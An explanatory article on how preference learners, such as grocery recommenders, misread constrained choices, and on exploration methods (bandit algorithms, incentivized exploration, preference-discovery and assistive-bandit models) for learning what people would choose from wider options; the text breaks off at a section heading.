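# Exploration and wider options as ways to learn what people would choose beyond their past exposure

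## Why past choices may not show what people would choose from more

A preference learner is a system that estimates what people want, usually from their choices, and acts on the estimate. Examples include the software that orders stock for a grocery chain and the recommender that fills a video feed. A choice is good evidence about the options a person had, but much poorer evidence about options the person never had, could not afford or never saw. Researchers in several fields have tried to gather the missing evidence by showing people unfamiliar items, paying for a first try or widening access, and then observing what they choose.

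Suppose a household's only nearby shop sells no fresh vegetables, and over a year the household buys tinned soup, frozen pizza and crisps. A grocery-delivery company gets the purchase records through a loyalty card and fits a model to them. Because the records show soup bought every week and spinach never, the model scores soup high and spinach near the bottom, even though no one has found out whether the household likes spinach. The company's app then shows soup on its opening screen. If the shop uses the same scores to decide what to stock, it orders more soup.

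The household's purchases are constrained choices, which means they were made from a set of options narrowed by price, place, information, law or a system's own display. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) makes the general point that preferences inferred from behaviour, which economists call revealed preferences, are reliable only for the choices people actually encounter.

### Inferring tastes from the wrong set of options

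Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what goes wrong when a robot is mistaken about which options a person considered. In their example, a store stocks two packs of peanuts, an expensive one in flashy packaging and a cheap one with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

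Their model treats people as noisily rational, meaning that the better an option is, the likelier a person is to pick it. Let C be the set of options, r(c) the value of option c to the person, and β a number for how reliably the person picks the best. Then the probability of choosing c is

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's values from the choice. This inference depends heavily on C, because the sum includes every option the person supposedly turned down.

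A made-up example shows how fast the error builds. Suppose β is 1, and soup is worth 1 to the household and crisps 0. The learner starts with even odds on two theories, that spinach is worth 2 to the household or that it is worth 0. If the learner's option set is correct and holds only soup and crisps, soup has a probability of 73% under both theories, so a purchase of soup leaves the odds even. If the learner wrongly includes spinach in the set, the probability of soup is 24% if spinach is worth 2 and 58% if it is worth 0. The odds against the theory that spinach is worth 2 are then about 2.4 to 1 after one purchase of soup, and more than 5,000 to 1 after ten.

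The harm from assuming the wrong option set depends largely on whether the person's best option was available to them. Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in small grid worlds, where a robot had to infer how much a person minded lava and long routes, and compared robots that had the wrong option set with robots that had the right one. When the person could choose the best option, the mistake lost almost no reward on average. When only the robot's assumed set contained it, the average loss was 0.23 points of reward if that set also included everything the person could choose, and 2.06 points if each set held options the other lacked. In the worst cases, the best option available to the person was the worst one in the robot's set, so the robot inferred the opposite of the person's real preferences. These were toy worlds with randomly drawn option sets, and the median loss was zero throughout,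 so a few large losses account for the averages. Still, a household that would have liked spinach is in the riskier situation, because its best option was out of reach.

### The feedback loop

Later data won't correct a wrong estimate here, because the system's own output determines that data. The app shows soup, the household buys soup or nothing, and the data for the next round of fitting again contains no spinach purchases. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, describe the same loop on video platforms, in which users respond only to what the system shows them, the system trains on their responses, and each user's profile becomes more fixed on what that user has already watched. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, use the term exposure bias for the underlying ambiguity that a missing click may mean the person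 wasn't interested or never saw the item.

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives an example with two toy film recommenders, one that follows its current estimates and one that recommends at random. Both can start by wrongly inferring that two users share a taste for drama. The random one then collects the data that separate the two users, while the other often drifts toward recommending the same films to everybody.

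Waiting longer does not reliably help. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) studied a "greedy" learner, which always picks whatever looks best so far. In the simplest case, each option gives a random reward of 1 or 0, and the learner starts by trying each once. If the best option happens to give 0 on that first try and another gives 1, the learner never returns to the best one, because its average stays at 0 while the other's stays above 0. The researchers proved that a greedy learner has some positive probability of getting stuck like this forever, unless knowing the true value of a worse option is enough to show that it is worse. This condition holds in some problems, such as when the values of two options add up to a known total. It's hard to see why it would hold for groceries, where enjoyment of soup is a poor guide to enjoyment of spinach. Bandit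 algorithms are designed to avoid getting stuck by sometimes choosing uncertain options to learn about them.

The loop can also make users behave more alike. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) reports simulations in which this happened, with no corresponding gain in utility, when systems trained on behaviour their own recommendations had shaped.

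One partial fix needs no new data. *Towards Fair Personalization by Avoiding Feedback Loops* (Çapan, Bozal and colleagues, 2020) found in simulations that a model that ignores the limits on what people see overrates promoted options and underrates withheld ones. Conditioning on what people actually saw corrected both biases. For the household, this turns odds of 5,000 to 1 against spinach back into even odds. Even odds are the right estimate given the data, but they don't help in deciding whether to stock spinach.

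### Access, exposure and trial

To learn more, someone has to bring the household into some degree of contact with vegetables. Access means that a person can get an option, as when a greengrocer opens next door. Exposure means that the option is in front of the person, on a screen or a shelf, as when spinach appears on the app's first page. Trial means using the option, as when the household eats spinach at dinner.

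Hacettepe University's library in Turkey gave its users access to 35,624 ebooks before deciding which to buy. Users opened 2,462 of them, and the other 33,162 had no recorded use. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias, 2026), which reviews this and similar cases, notes that lack of access cannot explain the unused titles, because every title was available. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias could not find a record, in this or any other library study, of which titles had ever been shown to a reader. A book may have no recorded use because the system never displayed it, because the reader didn't notice it, because the reader noticed it and passed it over, or because the reader used it through a channel the count missed. Only passing it over is evidence about preference. A library that treats every unused title as unwanted, and drops or demotes it, creates a feedback loop in which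 readers are even less likely to see and use that title.

Exposure can vary a lot even when access is equal. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias cite a study of roughly 21,000 printed books in which books at eye level were used in the library about 2.3 times as much as those on the bottom shelf. However, the study could not separate browsing from other ways readers might have reached a book.

Experiments tend to vary access, exposure or trial one at a time. A new supermarket changes access, a reshuffled feed changes exposure, and a voucher for a first purchase encourages trial. Even if a new supermarket doesn't change what people buy, a voucher might have done so.

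### When wants adjust to the options

The company could also ask the household whether it wants spinach, but the answer may have adjusted to what the shop sells. In La Fontaine's fable, a hungry fox that cannot reach the grapes on a high vine declares them unripe. In *Sour grapes*, first published in 1983, Elster (2016) writes that people tend to fit their aspirations to their possibilities, and he calls the resulting preferences adaptive. Such preferences often form without the person noticing. Elster was criticizing the utilitarian idea that satisfying wants is what matters. On that view, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes because he thinks they are sour, but he thinks so only because he is sure he will go without them.

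Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that adaptive preferences are a problem because their cause is hidden. The person has the preference because they believe something else is out of reach, and they are necessarily unaware that this is the reason. This separates the fox in the sour grapes fable from someone who knows the limits and deliberately learns to like what is available, which Elster calls character planning. For example, a cook might see that the shop has only tins and set out to get good at cooking from them.

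Constrained choice and adaptive preference can produce the same purchase record. A household that never buys spinach may want it but have no shop that stocks it, or may have stopped wanting it, so the lack of purchases is weak evidence for either explanation. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns cites Serene Khader, who has studied such cases among women in poverty and warns against finding a psychological cause where an outside constraint explains the behaviour. Robeyns still thinks adaptive preferences are real. Among British sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. But she also quotes the development researcher David Clark, who found only limited support for the wider claim that adaptation is common.

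### Four explanations for a changed choice

Suppose the household gets a month of cheap vegetables, and half a year later it is buying spinach every week. This change has at least four possible explanations.

The household may have liked spinach all along and only now found out. Spinach would then be what economists call an experience good, whose value people learn only by using it. The household would have gone through preference discovery, meaning it learned how much it likes spinach while its underlying taste stayed the same. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, show in a model that people will never learn some of their tastes, because trying a new item means giving up a familiar one. Learning is less likely for people who are poor, impatient or averse to risk, and for goods that are expensive or look unpromising beforehand. People's choices eventually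 become stable, but they can differ from what people would choose if they knew all their tastes.

To detect discovery, a researcher could ask household members to predict how much they will enjoy each plate of spinach, then rate it after eating. Under discovery, their predictions move toward their ratings, while the ratings stay roughly level. People who already knew spinach well should hardly change their predictions, and some newcomers should like it less than they expected. Discovery is harder if the household only eats spinach in lasagne, because it will struggle to tell which ingredient it enjoyed. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) shows that when tastes are fixed, whoever designs such combinations can speed up, slow or even stop the learning.

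Another possibility is preference change, where eating spinach made the household like it more. In that case the ratings themselves rise with each serving, and may keep rising after the novelty has worn off. This is hard to detect from purchase records alone. Shoppers tend to buy the same brand they bought last time, and Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, compared three explanations: loyalty created by past purchases, the effort of searching, and learning. An adaptive preference that disappears once spinach becomes available is also a change in taste, but the cause is availability, and the change could happen before the household eats any.

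Alternatively, the leaflet that came with the vegetables may have changed what the household bought by persuasion. Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, proposed a test for this. Advertising that informs should mainly affect people who have never tried the product, whereas advertising that adds prestige should also affect experienced users. In purchase data for a new brand of yogurt, the advertisements mainly affected people who had not tried it, which suggests that they worked by informing. For the household, the researcher could vary the leaflet and keep the vegetables the same. If an appeal with no new facts changes purchases even among people who know spinach well, persuasion is the likelier explanation. A learner's own success measure may miss the difference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying expressed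 preferences looks the same whether a system respected people's agency or shaped what they came to want.

Finally, the household may not have changed at all. After a month of vegetable purchases, the app has data on spinach and moves it to the first page. De Pasquale and colleagues model a user's behaviour at a given time as a function of the user's internal state and what the system recommends. Discovery, preference change and persuasion all affect behaviour through the internal state. A new first page changes the recommendations, so purchases can rise while the internal state stays the same. The app can test for this by showing the same page to this household and to a similar one that never had the cheap vegetables. If the gap between their vegetable purchases closes, the page was the cause.

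Does wider exposure change what people choose in the long run, after the subsidy or experiment ends? If it does, should a preference learner go by the choices the household made before it became familiar with spinach or the ones it made afterwards?

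## How exploration algorithms learn about untried options

In a bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among several options and sees only the payoff of the option they chose. The name comes from slot machines, which are nicknamed one-armed bandits. A gambler learns nothing about the machines they don't play. Thompson first studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where a doctor has to treat the next patient while finding out which treatment works best. Choosing what to show on the grocery app's opening screen is also a bandit problem.

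Researchers judge bandit algorithms by their regret, the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the best option. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, define it for options with fixed average payoffs. Let μ* be the average payoff of the best option, and μ(Iₜ) the average payoff of the option chosen in round t. Then the regret after n rounds is

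R(n) = n·μ* − E[μ(I₁) + μ(I₂) + … + μ(Iₙ)], where E is the expected value.

Each choice of a worse option therefore adds that option's shortfall to the regret. If regret grows in proportion to n, the algorithm keeps choosing worse options at the same rate. If regret grows more slowly than n, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

### A two-option example

Suppose option A is familiar, and the system has correctly estimated its average reward as 0.5. Option B is untried. Its true average reward is 0.7, but the system's initial estimate is 0.4.

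Pure exploitation, the greedy learner's rule, keeps the system on A, so over 1,000 rounds it loses 1,000 × 0.2 = 200.

Now suppose the system picks A or B by coin toss in a random 10% of rounds. Once it has learned that B is better, it picks A only when the coin lands on A, which happens in 5% of rounds, so it loses 50 × 0.2 = 10 per 1,000 rounds. It also loses some value before it learns this, because until then it tries B only once every 20 rounds on average. If one try reveals what B is worth, the loss from this delay is about 4. If the system needs ten tries, the delay lasts about 200 rounds and the loss is 38.

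If B's true value is 0.3, pure exploitation loses nothing. The exploring system still picks B in 5% of rounds, which loses 10 and only confirms that A was better.

Whether to explore depends on how likely each case is. A guess of 0.4 is right on average if B has a one in four chance of being worth 0.7 and a three in four chance of being worth 0.3. With those odds, pure exploitation loses 50 on average over 1,000 rounds. Although B will probably turn out to be worse, exploring loses less, about 11 if one try is enough and about 19 if it takes ten.

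### Rules for deciding when to explore

The coin-tossing system follows the epsilon-greedy rule. With K options, it picks the one that looks best so far with probability 1 − ε + ε/K and each of the others with probability ε/K. If ε is fixed, the system keeps tossing coins long after it has identified the best option. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) notes that a constant ε guarantees only linear regret.

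The designer can shrink ε over time instead. If ε falls as t^(−1/3), regret grows roughly as n^(2/3), according to Slivkins's *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024). Shrinking ε faster, in proportion to 1/t, can make regret grow only logarithmically. But the designer then has to know in advance roughly how much better the best option is than the next best, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that performance degrades quickly if this guess is off. Epsilon-greedy also ignores past results when it explores, so an option that has disappointed a hundred times gets as many random tries as one that has disappointed once.

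Upper confidence bound algorithms, or UCB, direct exploration towards the options about which the system knows least. A standard version tries everything once and then gives each option the score

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current round and n is the number of times the system has tried that option. It picks the highest score. Suppose that by round 1,000 it has tried A 900 times, with an average of 0.5, and B 100 times, with an average of 0.3. A scores 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.62 and B scores 0.3 + 0.37 = 0.67, so the system tries B again. Each new try shrinks B's bonus. While the system leaves B alone the bonus creeps back up, so it never abandons an option for good.

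Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that with this bonus, each worse option adds at most 8 ln n / Δ + 2 to the regret over n rounds, where Δ is the option's shortfall. With a shortfall of 0.2, the limit is about 278 after 1,000 rounds, which is useless because ignoring B altogether could add at most 200. After 100,000 rounds, the limit is about 463, while pure exploitation could add 20,000.

Actual losses are usually well below the limit. The table gives the regret in the two-option example. The UCB figures come from a rough calculation that ignores chance variation in the averages, and the figures for 10% exploration leave out the regret from first learning about B.

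| Rule | B pays 0.7, 1,000 rounds | B pays 0.7, 100,000 rounds | B pays 0.3, 1,000 rounds | B pays 0.3, 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure exploitation | 200 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% random exploration | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| UCB | about 26 | about 99 | about 26 | about 99 |

So the cruder rule can do better over a short run. UCB pulls ahead later, because it explores less and less.

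No algorithm can improve much on logarithmic growth. Lai and Robbins proved this in 1985 for algorithms that do reasonably well whatever the payoffs turn out to be. In the version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give, for payoffs of 0 or 1, regret in the long run is at least

ln n × Σ Δᵢ / kl(μᵢ, μ*), with the sum over the worse options,

where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how easily data can tell an option that pays p from one that pays q. If B pays 0.3 and A pays 0.5, the bound is about 2.4 ln n, so making the run ten times longer adds at least 5 or 6 to the regret.

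The proof compares the real situation with one in which B is slightly better than A. An algorithm that gave up on B too early would do badly in the second situation, so it has to try B often enough to tell the two situations apart. The longer the run, the more regret a wrong conclusion would cause, and the surer the algorithm needs to be. The condition that the algorithm does reasonably well in every situation is essential, because a system that always picks A has no regret when A is best, which is why pure exploitation has zeros in the table.

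The bound also depends on how much the options differ in value. When they are nearly equal, the system needs a long time to find the better one, though each mistake loses little. Slivkins shows that if the gap can be any size, the best achievable worst-case regret grows roughly as √n.

Thompson sampling, the method in Thompson's 1933 paper, explores by chance but keeps track of uncertainty. For payoffs of 0 or 1, it works like this:

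1. For each option, start with a probability distribution over its possible average payoffs. Thompson treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
2. Draw one value at random from each option's distribution.
3. Choose the option with the highest draw.
4. Observe the payoff, update that option's distribution by Bayes' rule, and repeat.

Suppose option A is known to have a success rate of 0.5. With no data on B, half of the success rates the system draws for B exceed 0.5, so it tries B half the time. If B succeeds in 3 of its first 10 tries, the chance of trying it again falls to about 11%. After 30 successes in 100 tries, the chance is about 3 in 100,000. The system explores less as evidence accumulates, without a preset schedule.

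Theorists took almost eighty years to explain why Thompson sampling works so well. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) proves that, with two options, the algorithm's regret is of order ln n / Δ + 1/Δ³, which is logarithmic in time n. Later work brought the constants close to the Lai and Robbins bound.

*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) finds that pure exploitation can be highly competitive over short periods, and that in some settings with many options, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. With enough options, the system may settle on a good one without ever finding the best. That may be good enough for a film service with thousands of titles, but not for a shop deciding whether to stock one particular vegetable.

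### Learning from similar people

The rules so far treat everyone alike, although one household may love spinach and another may hate it. A contextual bandit uses information about the person and the option to make each choice. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, built one called LinUCB and tested it on data from Yahoo's front page, with a payoff of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

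LinUCB describes each pairing of reader and article by a list of numbers x, and assumes that the chance of a click is a weighted sum of those numbers. It estimates the weights θₐ for article a from earlier showings, then gives the article the score

x·θₐ + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x).

The first term is the predicted chance of a click. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by α, which the designer sets. The matrix Aₐ records which kinds of reader have already seen the article, so the bonus is large for a reader unlike those. LinUCB shows the article with the highest score, records whether the reader clicks, and updates that article's weights and matrix.

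In a made-up grocery example, x might record only whether a household has children. If the app shows spinach to 99 households with children, the bonus for such households falls to a tenth of its starting size, but it stays the same for households without children because none of them have seen spinach yet.

Li and colleagues report that their algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit algorithm that ignored who the reader was, in a test on over 33 million events. The advantage grew when data were scarce. For K fixed articles and d features, they argue that regret grows roughly as √(KdT) over T rounds, if the expected click rate is a weighted sum of the features. Their test used recorded traffic in which articles had been chosen at random, so Yahoo had to explore before anyone could evaluate a better way of exploring. More recent systems put a similar linear model on top of a neural network,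 as Su and colleagues did on a video platform.

### Who bears the cost of a trial

Regret is a single total, so it doesn't show who loses and who gains from exploration. If all 1,000 rounds belong to one household, that household puts up with a few bad dinners and may eat better for years. On most platforms each round brings a different person, so early users try the untested options and later users benefit.

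In the two-option example, the first customer to try B expects 0.4 instead of 0.5, giving up 0.1. If one try reveals B's value, there is a one in four chance that all 999 later customers gain 0.2 each. The total expected gain is about 50, and the first customer gets none of it. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents*, conclude that people left to themselves will explore too little, and that the data will also be skewed because a film's ratings may come mostly from people who like that type of film. These findings don't settle whether it is fair for early users to bear the expected loss.

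### Persuading people to explore

Unlike a bandit algorithm, which picks the option itself, an app can only recommend one. Bayesian exploration is the study of how a recommender can get self-interested people to try uncertain options without paying them. The recommender usually does this by using what it has learned from earlier users.

In a variant of the example, customers don't know A's value either. They think A is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.8, which averages to 0.5, and they still expect B to be worth 0.4. The first customer therefore picks A, and the app records the result. If the app showed the second customer that result, that customer would try B only if A had turned out to be worth 0.2, which happens half the time.

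The app can get the second customer to try B more often by revealing less about what A paid. Suppose it recommends B every time A paid 0.2, and also half the time when A paid 0.8. A customer who knows this policy and is recommended B can infer that A pays 0.2 with probability 2/3 and 0.8 with probability 1/3. A's expected payoff is then 0.4, the same as B's, so the customer has no reason to refuse. The second customer now tries B 75% of the time instead of 50%, or slightly less if customers break ties in favour of A. A theorem in Slivkins's chapter shows that no messaging policy can exceed 75% here.

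Slivkins also describes a more general method, "hidden persuasion", in which the app mixes a few exploratory recommendations into many honest ones. Customers can't tell which kind they have received, and they do better on average by following the recommendation. In the example, he proves that they will comply if fewer than 1 in 30 recommendations is exploratory. The app can run any bandit algorithm within that share, and its regret grows at the same rate as before, multiplied by a factor that depends on people's initial beliefs and can be enormous.

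Some options can never be explored in this way. In the original example, everyone knows that A yields 0.5 and expects 0.4 from B, so the app has no information about A that could make B look better. When learning about one option reveals nothing about the other, persuasion can work only if the familiar option might turn out worse than people expect the new one to be. The household knows exactly how much it likes soup, so if it expects to like spinach less, no recommendation will get it to try some. Someone would have to lower the price of spinach or give the household new facts about it.

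Differences between people can also block exploration. Immorlica and colleagues give an example with two types of user and two options, a usual one and a new one. In one state of the world, the first type gets a reward of 3 from the usual option and 4 from the new one, while the second type gets 2 and 0. In the other state, the types swap rewards. Everyone initially prefers the usual option, which gives an average reward of 2.5, compared with 2 for the new one. If the recommender can observe the first user's type, that user's reward reveals the state, and the recommender can then direct the right people to the new option. If it can't observe types, it receives reports of 3 or 2 with equal probability in either state, so it learns nothing about the state however many people report. The new option then stays untried, even though half of the users would prefer it.

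These schemes also assume that people know only what the recommender tells them. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) considers users who may have heard from friends. In its example, the first option pays a fixed amount between 0 and 1, and people expect 0.5 from it and 0.4 from the second. Each user has a 50% chance of privately knowing everything that happened to earlier users. If the first option pays more than 0.4, informed users will refuse to try the second. The recommender can't tell who is informed, so it can't recommend exploring in a way that every user has reason to follow, and regret grows linearly. A different kind of message can still control regret in this example, but the researchers also found cases where no messaging policy can.

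Even without gossip, the assumptions about people are strong. Slivkins notes that real users may dislike being singled out for exploration or distrust recommendations that lack supporting evidence. They must also believe that the recommender will follow its announced policy.

### When everyone follows the recommendation

A recommender can also fail because people trust it too much. Komiyama and Noda (2021), in *Deviation-Based Learning*, study a recommender that has no data on payoffs and learns from whether people follow its advice. In their main example, a navigation app has data on current traffic, while local drivers know which roads are dangerous. If the app sends drivers down an empty road and the locals refuse to take it, the app can infer that something is wrong with the road.

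This works only while drivers sometimes ignore the app's recommendations. Once the app is fairly good, the value of its traffic data outweighs its remaining mistakes, and drivers follow it without using their own knowledge. Their choices then reveal nothing about what they know, so the app never corrects those mistakes. Komiyama and Noda prove that regret under this simple policy grows almost linearly.

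Komiyama and Noda propose adding a third message for when the two routes look about equally good, which tells the driver so and leaves the choice to them. The driver's choice then shows in which direction the app's estimate is off. In simulations with 10,000 users, average regret was 11.82 when the app always recommended a route and 0.127 when it could also send this message. It was 3.23 under a policy that first put learning quickly ahead of early users' interests and then exploited what it had learned. With the third message, total regret stays below a fixed limit however many users arrive. They warn companies against measuring success by the share of users who follow recommendations, because that share can be high when the system has stopped learning.

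The method draws out knowledge people already have. It suits a household that knows it hates spinach and keeps deleting it from the basket. A household that has never eaten spinach lacks that knowledge, so its choices would mostly reveal guesses.

### What the models take for granted

Most of these results assume that tastes are fixed, and the guarantees weaken when payoffs drift. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) reports that regret then grows at a rate of at least √n, even under simple assumptions. If payoffs can respond in any way to the system's own past choices, regret can grow linearly in the worst case. Regret also becomes hard to interpret, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note, because a system that had always chosen the best option would have faced different payoffs. A household that comes to like spinach by eating it creates this difficulty.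 A household that is still finding out whether it likes spinach creates a milder version, since its early reactions may be a poor guide to its later ones.

Except for deviation-based learning, the methods also assume that the system observes the payoff. A grocery app records that a family bought spinach, but not whether they enjoyed it or let it go bad. Komiyama and Noda note that real recommenders rarely observe payoffs, and that the ratings they use instead have several biases.

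Finally, the theory assumes that a single bad trial does little harm. Payoffs usually lie between 0 and 1, so one bad choice lowers the total by at most 1, which is trivial over 100,000 rounds. That assumption fails when the navigation app tests a dangerous road, because the bad payoffs it learns from are accidents. For a family on a tight budget, a dinner that nobody eats may be a missed meal, so the family may well refuse to take part. If the app then records a payoff of zero each time it shows spinach that the household can't afford, more exploration will only strengthen its estimate that the household doesn't want any.

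## Models of people who are still learning or forming their tastes

Two families of models relax the assumption that people's tastes are fixed and known to them. In models of preference discovery, people still have to learn what they like, while in models of preference change, experience alters what they like. The difference matters when, for example, a temporary supply of cheap vegetables ends, because a discovered taste for vegetables should last while an acquired one may fade.

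### Discovering a taste by trying it

Plott (1996) proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. It holds that people have stable preferences but may have to discover them through practice and feedback before their choices reflect them. Many psychologists think instead that people construct preferences while choosing, in which case there may be no stable taste to find.

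Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, cite laboratory results that fit Plott's view. In one experiment, people chose repeatedly between gambles that often produce the Allais paradox, a well-known inconsistency in choice. Repetition made them more consistent only when they also received feedback. This is only suggestive, since feedback may teach people how the gambles work and nothing about what they like. Klein, Walsh and Zhang (2025), in *Do I Really Want to Buy This?*, point out that evidence from real markets is even scarcer.

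Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, turned the idea into a formal model. A person chooses something to consume now, c, together with a menu A to choose from later. They don't know their own utility function u, but they assign a probability μ(u) to each one they might have, and consuming c reveals u(c). For a definite c, they value the pair at

W(c, A) = Σ μ(u) · [u(c) + δ · V(A, u(c))], with the sum over every possible u,

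where V(A, u(c)) is the expected utility of the best item on the menu, given what c revealed, and δ is the weight on the later choice.

Suppose the household knows that soup is worth 0.5 and thinks spinach has a one in four chance of being worth 0.7 and is otherwise worth 0.3. If tomorrow's menu offers only soup, the household should eat soup tonight as well, because 0.5 beats the 0.4 it expects from spinach. If tomorrow's menu offers both, spinach tonight is worth 0.4 + 0.55δ and soup is worth 0.5 + 0.5δ, where δ is the total weight of future dinners relative to tonight's. The household then tries spinach if δ is above 2.

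Someone who read each dinner as a preference would conclude that the household prefers soup one night and spinach the next, although its beliefs about both foods are the same. A preference learner can make the same mistake by treating a first purchase as a sign that the household expects to enjoy the food. Cooke shows that the reversal still reveals that the person is unsure of their own taste.

The model also allows for indirect learning, so someone can learn from a ride with one taxi app how much they would like its competitor. It leaves out habits, changing tastes, a liking for variety, and people who work out what they want just by thinking about it.

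### Why some tastes stay undiscovered

Delaney and colleagues ask which goods a person will never try. In their model, one "nibble" of a food tells a person exactly how much she likes it, she never forgets, and she knows which of her tastes she has yet to learn. In each period she has a fixed income, which she can't save, and a random selection of goods to spend it on. A familiar good, such as bread, is always available.

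She tries an unfamiliar food if she comes across it, can afford a nibble, and

enjoyment given up now < δ × expected future gain from knowing her taste,

where δ now measures her patience. The future gain is never negative, because she can ignore the food after a bad first taste. But the gain is finite, and a nibble has a minimum size, so the trial has a real cost. If she could learn from a single atom of spinach, the cost would vanish and she would eventually try everything.

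When she would give up more than she would gain by trying the food, she skips it and learns nothing from doing so. She may still try it on a day when the other foods on sale are less tempting. But if she turns it down when the standby is the only alternative, she will never try it unless her opinion of other foods changes. Finding a new favourite makes her less likely to try it, since the favourite is often what she would have to give up.

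The soup and spinach numbers show why some people learn less than others. The table assumes the household chooses one dinner a week, indefinitely, and that each week counts for a fixed fraction of the week before. The last column gives the fraction above which trying spinach is worthwhile. In the second row, the money for spinach would otherwise buy soup plus bread worth another 0.1. In the third, the household dislikes gambles and treats an uncertain first dinner as worth 0.35 instead of 0.4.

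| Household | Cost of trying spinach | Expected gain per later week | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Poorer | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.89 |
| Risk-averse | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Finds spinach on sale one week in ten | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.95 |
| Sure that spinach is worth 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | never tries it |

Poverty makes a household less likely to try spinach for two reasons. The household gives up more to try it, and it gains less from liking it because it will have to give up bread every time it buys some. With a patience of 0.85, the original household tries spinach and the poorer one never does, even if both would love it. Delaney and colleagues point out that the people least likely to learn their tastes are often already disadvantaged, so undiscovered tastes add to their losses.

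The errors that remain also tend to be underestimates, because someone who overrates a food is likely to try it and find out, while someone who underrates it may never try it. The economists argue informally that people therefore grow more pessimistic about the things they haven't tried. If so, asking people about unfamiliar foods will tend to understate how much they would like them. In an online test of the theory, *Preference discovery* (2025), participants learned most but not all of their assigned preferences.

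### When each meal mixes several foods

The nibble assumption is generous, because real meals have several ingredients. In the model of Della Lena and colleagues, the person feels only how good the whole meal was, with some noise, and estimates the value of each ingredient by least squares from every meal so far. The uncertainty of the estimates is

Var = σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and each row of X lists what was in one meal.

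Suppose the household has eaten spinach with cheese ten times and the same amount of cheese alone once. The variance of its estimate for spinach is 1.1σ². Ten more dinners of spinach with cheese would teach it little about spinach, lowering the variance only to 1.05σ². A single plate of plain spinach would lower it to about 0.52σ².

A seller who knows the household's mistakes can stop it from learning. If the household underrates spinach and overrates cheese by the same amount, a dish with equal parts of each will taste, on average, as good as expected, so the household will have no reason to revise either estimate. A seller who doesn't know the mistakes can still slow learning by offering the combinations that dominate past meals, or speed it up by breaking those combinations apart. An app that suggests recipes based on what people usually buy together would slow learning, even if nobody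 intended it to.

### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person who is still learning what they like. In each round the person asks for an option, and the robot either provides it or substitutes another. The person then experiences the payoff, which the robot never observes. A grocery app would be in this position if it could swap items in the household's basket but couldn't find out whether the household enjoyed the meal.

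If the household already knows what it likes and asks for its favourite more often than for anything else, the app only needs to deliver whatever the household has requested most. Its total regret then stays below a fixed limit however long this goes on, whereas the regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm must keep growing at least logarithmically.

The app can successfully help a household that is still learning, as long as the household asks most often for whatever has been best on average so far. The app delivers every option from time to time, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise delivers the most requested one. The household therefore gets enough experience with every option to end up requesting the best one most often, and average regret per round falls to zero.

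The plan can fail without those extra deliveries. Suppose the household tries spinach once, has a bad dinner and goes back to requesting soup. An app that only delivers the most requested item will send soup forever, and the household will have no reason to ask for anything else. Chan and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability, so the team can keep losing value at a constant rate.

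They also found that a person who learns well alone can be harder to help. Someone who repeats an option after a good result and switches at random after a bad one does badly alone, because they leave the best option every time it disappoints. But the robot can tell from each request exactly how the last round went, so it can run any bandit algorithm as if it had seen the payoffs itself. Someone who uses Thompson sampling makes better use of their own experience, but their choices are partly random, so the robot can't tell from them what the person has just learned.

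In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, help raised the total reward of the repeat-or-switch learner by 3.75 and that of the Thompson sampler by only 0.60. With help, the repeat-or-switch learner's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. Across the strategies tested, regret was lower when a person's first five requests carried more information about which option was best (a correlation of −0.82).

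The robot also has to account for the fact that the person is learning. When it assumed that the person already knew their preferences, its help left four of the five kinds of learner worse off. The repeat-or-switch learner earned 1.97 less reward than with no help. The simulated learners were simple algorithms, though, and it isn't clear which of them, if any, resembles a family doing its shopping.

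### Learning from yes and no

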